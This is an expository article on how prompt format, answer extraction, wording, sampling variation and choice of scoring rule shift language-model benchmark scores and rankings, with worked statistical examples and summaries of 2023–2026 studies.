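On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid grading ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the ranking of models became much more consistent. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 56 percent because the judge accepted answers that rigid grading had missed.

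Grading by fixed rules can also work well. On the MATH benchmark, the grading software simplified expressions and recognized equivalent answers, and the scores were about as stable as those from the model judge.

Three students checked the judge by grading 600 responses from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts mostly matched the judge's. Across all 12 templates, 73 percent of questions had the same result, but only 52 percent did on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The template therefore changed whether the model was right on about a quarter of questions, but the average scores hardly moved, so a tester who looked only at averages would miss the effect.

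All of these templates were prose, so the study doesn't show how much of a gap between prose and programs comes from grading. Grading could distort that comparison more, because a program may change the form of the answer more than a reworded sentence does.

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, found a severe case by changing the required answer format but not the questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 was told to reply in JSON without extra formatting, but 85 percent of its responses began with the marks that open a code block. The software could read only 2.8 percent of the responses, and the model's accuracy was 0.7 percent. Averaged over seven tasks, Phi-4's best and worst answer formats were 76 points apart, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. Across all four models, a 10-point drop in readable answers was associated with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy.

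Extraction errors can also make a useless change look like an improvement. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examined a math test whose prompt required answers in the form `\boxed{ANSWER}`. In some responses, the model copied that placeholder instead of replacing it with a number, and in others it left out the box. On one set of problems, the entire gain from a method that had seemed to improve the model's math came from fixing these two faults.

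*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in tests with images. A vision-language model may find the right object in a photo but give its coordinates in a layout the scoring software doesn't accept, or read the right number from a chart but leave out the required label. The software then marks a correct answer wrong. The researchers wrote training questions that stated the required form, and checked form and content separately.

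Training on the researchers' full dataset changed scores on nine general benchmarks only slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 66.8 to 67.2 percent, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell from 63.7 to 63.4 percent. The researchers think better answer extraction explains part of Qwen's gain, but they didn't count how many correct answers the extraction software had rejected. The training may also have changed the answers themselves.

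Regrading the same responses is a more direct check. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) first accepted only answers in the required form, then looked for answers in many other forms. Someone comparing prose with programs can grade both formats this way and report the share of unreadable answers in each. If the gap shrinks under the looser grading, answer extraction caused part of it. A person should also grade a sample of responses by hand without knowing which format produced them.

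Extraction failures depend heavily on the model and the test, so one overall failure rate isn't enough. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that software could not extract an answer from 8 percent of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's responses on ARC-Challenge and 47 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge.

### Examples, token limits and tools

A program description often ends with a sample call and its output, which serve as a solved example. If the prose version has no example, the program has an advantage unrelated to its format.

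Adding one example to a prompt can change a model's score substantially. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 52.5 with no examples, 86.5 with one and 55.3 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best with none, scoring 90.7, and fell to 63.5 with two. These scores are from after the researchers fixed faulty answer extraction, which had caused some of the 70B model's apparent decline. Prose and program prompts should therefore contain the same examples, with the same amount of working. Giving both formats the same token budget won't ensure this, because fewer examples fit in the longer format.

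Setting the same limit on response length for both formats can also be unfair. If a program leads a model to write out every variable, the model may reach the limit before it gives an answer. Mehta allowed only 24 tokens per response, even in the condition that asked for reasoning first. More tolerant extraction can't recover an answer that was never written. Researchers can check for this problem by counting how many responses reach the limit in each format, then raise the limit for both until almost none do.

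The tester should also control for tools, since running a program added 31 points to accuracy in the experiment by Tong and colleagues. To measure how well a model follows a description without tools, the tester should turn off code execution in both conditions and check the logs for tool calls. Giving the model an interpreter in both conditions doesn't make them equal, because it still has to translate the prose description into code before running it.

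### Variation between runs

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, because software usually picks each token partly at random. Mehta ran every prompt five times, and the answers differed in 42 percent of the sets of five.

A null test estimates how large a gap run-to-run variation can produce. The tester runs the same prose version twice and measures the difference in accuracy, which can't be due to format. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test, with two samples from the same model. If two prose runs often differ by 5 points, a single 6-point gap between prose and program is weak evidence of a format effect.

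Averaging several runs of each item reduces the uncertainty caused by variation in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that this variation typically adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does. In one of its examples, a paired comparison needs a difference of 8 points to be statistically significant, but only 2 to 4 points if the tester averages repeated runs.

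### A paired test on 300 rules

Suppose a model attempts 300 rules once in each format, with these invented results:

| | Solved as a program | Not solved as a program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in prose | 159 | 24 | 183 |
| Not solved in prose | 42 | 75 | 117 |
| Total | 201 | 99 | 300 |

The model's accuracy is 61 percent with prose and 67 percent with programs, so the format gap is +6 points. McNemar's test asks whether chance could easily produce a gap this large. It uses only the 66 rules that the model solved in one format and not the other. If format made no difference, each of these rules would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 33 to 33. The actual split is 42 to 24:

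McNemar's statistic = (42 − 24)² / (42 + 24) = 324 / 66 = 4.91

If format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). The gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 11.3 points, so the effect could still be very small.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes a significant result slightly less likely. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) does this when comparing models on 346 paired items. With this correction, the statistic here would be 17² / 66 = 4.38, with a p-value of about 0.04.

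An unpaired test gives a different result because it treats the scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of 300 rules. It divides the gap by a standard error based on the average accuracy of 64 percent:

z = 0.06 / √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 300) = 0.06 / 0.0392 = 1.53

The p-value is now about 0.13, which is not significant. The unpaired test ignores the pairing, so it overestimates the uncertainty.

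McNemar's test accounts for chance but can't detect a flaw in the comparison. Suppose the model had also solved 6 of the 42 "program only" rules in prose, but the software failed to read those answers. The correct split would be 36 to 24, a gap of 4 points with a p-value of about 0.12. Six grading errors in 300 prose answers would therefore be enough to make a nonsignificant result appear significant.

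### A randomized trial of prose and labelled instructions

In *Does the way we write a theory change the program ...*, Panossian (2026) tried to rule out many of these problems in advance. The trial, SPECFORM, tested whether two models would write more similar programs from a theory when it was given as labelled instructions instead of connected prose.

The materials were five short accounts based on psychological theories, each made up of five statements. Here is an invented statement in both formats:

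| Connected prose | Labelled instructions |
|---|---|
| With the evidence unchanged, if we raise the source's reliability, then confidence rises. | HOLD FIXED: the evidence unchanged<br>INTERVENE: raise the source's reliability<br>REQUIRED DIRECTION: confidence rises |

Both formats used identical phrases for the content, and the prompts' word counts could differ by at most 3 percent. The labelled version is still English, so the trial is only indirect evidence about program descriptions.

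Panossian set up 16 blocks, each with two places, one for prose and one for labelled instructions. A public random number decided, with even odds in each block, which place got which format. NIST generated the number after Panossian had sealed the analysis plan, so the plan could not have been written to suit the assignment. In every block, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each received all five accounts in both formats, for a total of 320 requests.

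Each response had to be a program of 11 equations in a fixed notation. All 320 programs were valid, so unreadable responses could not have favored either format. Software then tested the programs in two stages. The first varied one input at a time and recorded how the outputs changed. The second varied two inputs together to see whether the effect of one depended on the other.

The first main measure was how much closer the two models' programs for the same account became with labelled instructions:

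reduction in distance = 2 × (prose distance − labelled distance) / (prose distance + labelled distance)

For example, if the distance between the two programs was 0.6 with prose and 0.4 with labels, the reduction would be 2 × 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.4. A positive number means the labels made the programs more alike. The second main measure was how often programs for the same account were closer to each other than to programs for different accounts.

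Panossian registered 27 criteria for each stage and required all of them to hold in two analyses, one using the measured changes in the outputs and one using their ranks. For example, the average reduction in distance had to be at least 0.15, with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Of the 108 checks, 19 passed, so the results did not support the hypothesis in either stage. On the second main measure, programs for the same account were closer in 47 to 52 percent of comparisons, which is about what chance would produce and far below the required 80 percent.

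The reduction in distance was the only main measure to show an effect, and it did so only in the second stage.

| Inputs changed | Reduction using measured changes | Reduction using ranks |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.031 (p = 0.40) | −0.038 (p = 0.85) |
| Two together | 0.517 (p = 0.001) | 0.069 (p = 0.03) |

The p-values come from recalculating the result for all 65,536 ways the 16 coin tosses could have fallen. Only 82 gave a reduction as large as 0.517. That result passed a stricter threshold of 0.0025, which allows for the trial's 20 tests, and remained significant when Panossian removed the block with the largest effect. But the same comparison using ranks gave 0.069, less than half the required 0.15, and was no longer significant after a similar removal.

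Panossian offers two explanations. The true effect may be small, with a few blocks inflating the larger figure, or using ranks may compress the distances, making 0.15 harder to reach. The trial can't distinguish between them.

The lack of other effects is not strong evidence that the format doesn't matter. The trial had only 16 independent blocks, regardless of how many requests each contained. It also had no positive control, a comparison with a known effect that would show whether the method could detect one. For each of the 11 outputs, 68 to 96 percent of the recorded changes were exactly zero, so the programs often didn't respond to the inputs.

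SPECFORM measured how similar the generated programs were, not how accurate they were. Two identical programs that both misrepresented the account would count as a success. Its results therefore can't be combined with the format gaps from other experiments, but its matched phrases, random assignment and criteria set in advance would also suit a test of accuracy.

### Separating format from wording

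Even when the content is identical, the labels add words such as "INTERVENE" that the prose lacks. Panossian notes that those words, rather than the format, could cause any effect, and cites two studies that make this plausible.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined why prompts with the same meaning lead to different outputs. They studied small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and measured the probability each gave to the correct next token. For two similar prompts, they derived an approximate limit on how much the logarithm of that probability can change:

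change in log probability ≤ sensitivity to the internal state × distance between the two internal states

If the sensitivity is 0.1 and the distance is 2, the limit is 0.2, so the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the limit stayed high. An image classifier, by contrast, tends to bring pictures of the same kind of object closer together as it processes them.

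A high limit allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs. Liu and Chu found stronger evidence when they forced the two internal states to be the same at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the effect of wording. Typing errors moved the internal states further than synonyms did. Liu and Chu did not test programs. A change in probability also doesn't always change the answer. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.9 with one prompt and 0.6 with another will usually choose it both times.

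A format change can also alter a model's internal processing without changing its answer. In an example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), changing "Answer" to "ANSWER" altered how parts of the input combined to produce the model's choice, but the model still chose the same correct answer.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked at which words make results more stable. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in 10 ways, then gave the originals and rewrites, 132,000 in all, to Qwen-Plus. Grok 4 Fast scored the quality of the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also varied less in score between versions, and they more often used technical terms and explicit commands, such as "Validate function parameters" instead of "Check the inputs".

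Adding such terms and commands to coding instructions raised the average score from 77 to 83 and reduced the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7. For creative writing, it reduced the variation but lowered the average from 79 to 73. High scores may be more stable partly because scores near 100 have little room to vary.

The study also measured judged quality rather than accuracy, and many of its rewrites were not equivalent to the originals. Some added irrelevant stories or made the request vaguer, and one "improved" prompt specified QuickSort when the original only requested a sorted list. Programs contain exact terms and commands, so a researcher who compares them with vaguer prose could mistake the benefit of those words for a benefit of the format.

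Testers can better separate the effect of format from the effect of wording by using the same terms in both formats and writing several versions of each. If five equivalent prose versions score between 58 and 68 percent, a score of 67 percent from one program is no evidence that programs work better. The analysis also has to keep all the versions of a rule together, because 1,500 answers to five wordings of 300 rules still cover only 300 separate rules. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, to estimate uncertainty.

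## What does the format do to comparisons between models?

People often use benchmark scores to judge which of two models is better. Changing the format can lower every model's score without changing their order, or it can put a different model first, depending on how much the format gap differs between models.

Suppose two models attempt the same rules in both formats, with these invented results:

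| | Prose (%) | Programs (%) | Format gap (points) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 64 | −8 | 68 |
| Model B | 68 | 74 | +6 | 71 |
| A minus B | +4 | −10 | −14 | −3 |

If both models had lost 8 points with programs, B would have scored 60 and A would still have led by 4. But B gained 6 points, so A wins with prose and B wins with programs. The format-by-model interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

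**interaction = A's format gap − B's format gap = −8 − 6 = −14**

A's lead with programs is its lead with prose plus the interaction, 4 − 14 = −10, so A falls behind. The order reverses only if the interaction favors the model that is behind with prose and is larger than the other model's lead.

Some experiments in earlier sections contain such reversals. On ShARC, the questions about conversational rules that Puerto and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 beat Mixtral by 9 points with prose and lost by 4 with code, an interaction of about −13. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also had opposite gaps in the goods exchange. An interaction can also change the size of a lead without reversing it. Claude Opus 5 followed the comment rule tested by Tsuchida and colleagues more often than Claude Sonnet 5 did with all four prose wordings, by 6 to 53 points depending on the wording.

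An interaction is harder to measure than a gap because it combines the errors of two gaps. If each gap had a standard error of 3.7 points, as in the earlier example with 100 puzzles, and the errors were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of √(3.7² + 3.7²) = 5.2 points. An interaction of 14 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, but one of 6 easily could. Finding a significant gap for one model and no significant gap for the other doesn't establish an interaction, because the two gaps may still be close. The tester has to test the interaction itself, preferably by calculating it for each item and averaging.

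### Rankings that move with layout and wording

Changes much smaller than a switch from prose to code can change how models rank. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after labels like "Passage" and "Answer". They tried 10 layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median difference between a model's best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

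Sclar and colleagues also found that changing the layout could reverse a comparison between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, which are now several generations old. When one model led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout about 14 percent of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76 percent of these reversals, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found similar instability on leaderboards, where reordering the answer choices or changing how software selected the model's answer moved models by up to eight places.

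A more recent example comes from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many accept an instruction describing the task, and one widely used leaderboard lets developers choose the instruction for their own model. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six small open models on 11 datasets, with about 40 instructions per dataset. bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults.

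Any of the six models could rank first if it had its best instructions and the others had their worst, even bge-small, which ranked last with the default instructions. This would require one party to choose every model's instructions, which doesn't happen on a public leaderboard but could happen when a company compares its own model with its rivals'. Most of the models' published scores were also above the median for the instructions tested. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the instruction that worked best during development.

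Sclar's experiment and the embedding study show that a ranking can depend on presentation even when the task stays the same, though neither compares prose with programs.

### Newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger models still have this problem. They changed benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, and tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. For each kind of change, the table shows how far accuracy fell from the original questions to the version with the lowest accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

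| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 (points lost) | GPT-5 (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 5 points more than it lowered Claude's, enough to reverse a small lead. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its accuracy may be steadier in ordinary use. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy but only slightly reduced its average loss under the most damaging word changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

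Among six open models, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases. That figure counts swaps between two neighbors as well as complete reshuffles, and the researchers ran each version only once, so some swaps were probably due to chance. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt changed the ranking much more than splitting words did.

Another cause of reordering is that a standard prompt can prevent some models from showing their working. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, compared the standard prompts of HELM, a benchmark suite that Stanford researchers developed, with four alternatives. Some of the alternatives asked for step-by-step reasoning or included solved examples. When each model had its best prompt, the ranking of six models changed on five of seven benchmarks. Three pairs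 of models changed places as follows:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Standard prompt (%) | Each model's best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |

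The two leads on MMLU-Pro are small enough to be due to chance. The change on MedCalc-Bench is much clearer, because o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared. OpenAI built o3 Mini to reason before answering, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested, did so only when prompted to. With the standard prompt, therefore, only o3 Mini was reasoning. A comparison of prose and programs could have the same flaw if one format led some models to write out their working.

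Rankings are sometimes stable when the wording changes. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 222 questions about language and literature, in their original form and in up to ten rewordings. Thirteen models had the same rank on the original and reworded questions, and none moved more than two places. Claude Fable 5 came first on both, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol swapped second and third place.

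The swap may have nothing to do with wording, because people graded the original answers, while Sol graded the reworded ones and may have favored its own. The stability is also limited evidence, because the models' scores on the original questions ranged from about 3 to 72 percent, and large differences in ability are hard to reverse. Foster and colleagues also averaged over the rewordings, which would hide any single wording that changed the order.

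None of these tests compares prose with programs. Among tests of 2026 models, Yu and colleagues' test of banking procedures comes closest, although most of its models were open. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked fourth of six when given the official prose and tied for first when given the program as text. But it led Qwen3.7-Plus by only one task out of 125, and the program also contained instructions that the official prose lacked.

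### Estimating performance over many prompts

Testers can use many prompts to reduce the risk of being misled by one. For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks. A person removed the faulty ones, 10 to 16 percent of the total, and the researchers tested the rest on up to 16 open models, using a random sample of 100 items per task. In one case, T0pp ranked first with one wording and ninth with another. The researchers had picked that pair of wordings because the resulting rankings disagreed, so it shows an extreme change rather than a typical one.

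Testing every wording on every item is expensive, so Mizrahi and colleagues used two shortcuts for OpenAI's models. To estimate average performance, they gave each item a randomly chosen wording, scored the whole set and repeated this 20 times. To find the best wording, they used a knockout:

1. Test every wording on 10 items.
2. Test the best 100 wordings on another 10 items.
3. Test the best 10 wordings on all the remaining items, and keep the winner.

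With 175 wordings and 100 items, the knockout needs 1,750 + 1,000 + 800 = 3,550 answers instead of 17,500, but it can discard a good wording that scores poorly by chance on the first 10 items.

Sclar and colleagues used software that divided its budget equally between searching for the best layout and searching for the worst. It tested layouts on small batches of items and concentrated on those that looked most promising for each search. For GPT-3.5, it covered 320 layouts at an average cost of less than $10 per task.

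Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimated the whole distribution of scores. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a statistical model from educational testing, where students may answer different questions but still need comparable marks. For a single language model, it works like this:

1. Write a set of prompt templates, say 100.
2. Choose a small sample of template-question pairs, so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
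3. Run only those pairs and mark each answer right or wrong.
4. Use the results to estimate how helpful each template is (θ) and how difficult each question is (β).
5. Predict the results for the pairs that weren't run.
6. Combine the real and predicted results into a score for each template, and put the 100 scores in order.

The prediction in step 5 uses this formula:

**probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))**

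A template with θ = 1 gives a 73 percent chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27 percent chance on a harder one with β = 2.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 templates on all of them would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval gave accurate estimates from about 28,000 answers, as many as two ordinary runs produce. The middle of the distribution was easier to estimate than the extremes. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as a poor result for someone without that expertise.

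The full results for 15 open models on MMLU temper the more alarming findings. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest average over all 57 subjects with every template. Within a single subject, though, a typical model's scores with its best and worst templates were about 10 points apart.

To compare prose with programs, a tester could write 50 templates of each kind and estimate the two distributions separately. A single pool of 90 prose templates and 10 programs would mostly measure prose. PromptEval's formula also gives each template one level of helpfulness for all questions, so it can't represent the possibility that a program might help with loops but hurt with questions of judgment.

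### Which score is fair?

A tester who has scores for several formats still has to choose which one to rank the models by. This choice matters even in the simple example above.

| Scoring rule | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose for both | 72 | 68 | A |
| Programs for both | 64 | 74 | B |
| Each model's best format | 72 | 74 | B |
| Average of the two formats | 68 | 71 | B |
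| Each model's worst format | 64 | 68 | B |

**One fixed format** takes the least work. Every model gets the same input, and new scores stay comparable with old ones. HELM's developers, whom Aali and colleagues quote, also wanted simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". But identical input isn't neutral if it suits some models better than others. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a layout worked for one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so no single layout would have been fair to all of them.

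Scoring **each model with its best format** makes sense for a company that will build one product around one model. The company can try many prompts and keep the one that scores highest, and Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this score for that purpose. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy were 70 percent with each of five formats, and each format were tested on a separate set of 100 items, the best of the five scores would average about 75 percent. The prompt with the highest score may also not be the best one. According to *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the ranking of prompts changes considerably with the random seed and the number of items, especially when there are few items.

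Choosing the format on one set of items and scoring it on another removes this inflation, but a developer who can run a longer search still has an advantage. Aali and colleagues warn that optimizing prompts could encourage people to game leaderboards. They suggest using standard sets of prompts and having developers disclose how much they searched.

**An average over formats** makes a lucky or unlucky prompt matter less. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who are presenting a new model. But it can describe a level of performance that few users would see. On one rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74 percent with its best wording and 17 percent on average, so a user with a good prompt and a user with a typical one would have very different opinions of the model. To reward both a high peak and consistency, Mizrahi and colleagues propose a combined score:

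**combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))**

For Falcon that is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32.

An average also depends on how much weight each format gets. In the example, B has the higher average because prose and programs count equally. If a share *s* of the tasks were programs, the models would tie when 72 − 8*s* = 68 + 6*s*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.29. A would therefore be the better choice for someone whose tasks are 80 percent prose.

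**Worst-case performance** matters to people who can't be expected to know which phrasing suits a model. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* that it should serve as a lower limit on performance. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request and had a GPT-4 model compare seven models' responses with its own. The table shows estimated win rates for two of the seven.

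| Model | Original request (%) | Worst version (%) | Average (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |

Llama was ahead of Gemma on the original and worst versions but behind on the average and best versions. The worst-case scores look very low partly because Cao and colleagues picked the worst version separately for each request, and no single style of prompt would do so badly throughout. The lowest of 11 noisy results also tends to be too low, and the highest too high. Users can't simply avoid the bad versions, because the worst paraphrases were almost never the same for all seven models.

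**The format of the intended use** is the best basis for comparison when a tester knows what that use will be. A bank whose procedures are in prose needs to know how well models handle prose. Their scores in their best format, or averaged across formats, matter little to the bank unless it's willing to convert the procedures. A public benchmark has no single intended use, and its users may have different mixtures of prose and code, so publishing separate prose and program scores would serve them better. Each reader could then choose one score or weight the two, which isn't possible with a combined score alone.

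### Reporting scores and reading a single one

A benchmark that tests both formats should publish:

- each model's accuracy in each format, with the format gap and its uncertainty;
- the interaction for any pair of models whose order it reports, also with its uncertainty;
- the exact prompts, the number of wordings in each format, and how many others the testers tried and dropped;
- the settings for reasoning, response length and tools, and the share of unreadable answers in each format;
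- the result for every item, so that other people can run paired tests.

Testing five wordings in each of two formats would take ten runs instead of one. Giving each item one randomly chosen wording per format would take about two runs and still estimate the average score for each format, though with more noise and without a reliable score for any single wording.

Most published scores cover only one format. A high score shows that the model can do the task in that format, but a low score could be due to either the task or the format. A ranking is also evidence mainly about the format tested. It carries over to the other format unless the interaction is larger than the lead, and some interactions in earlier sections were large. For example, the one between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-7B on the official banking procedures was 27 points.

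A lead of 3 or 4 points with prose is therefore little reason to expect the same model to lead with programs, but a lead of 40 points would probably remain. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores can find out which does better by running both on a few hundred of their own tasks, written in the format they plan to use.
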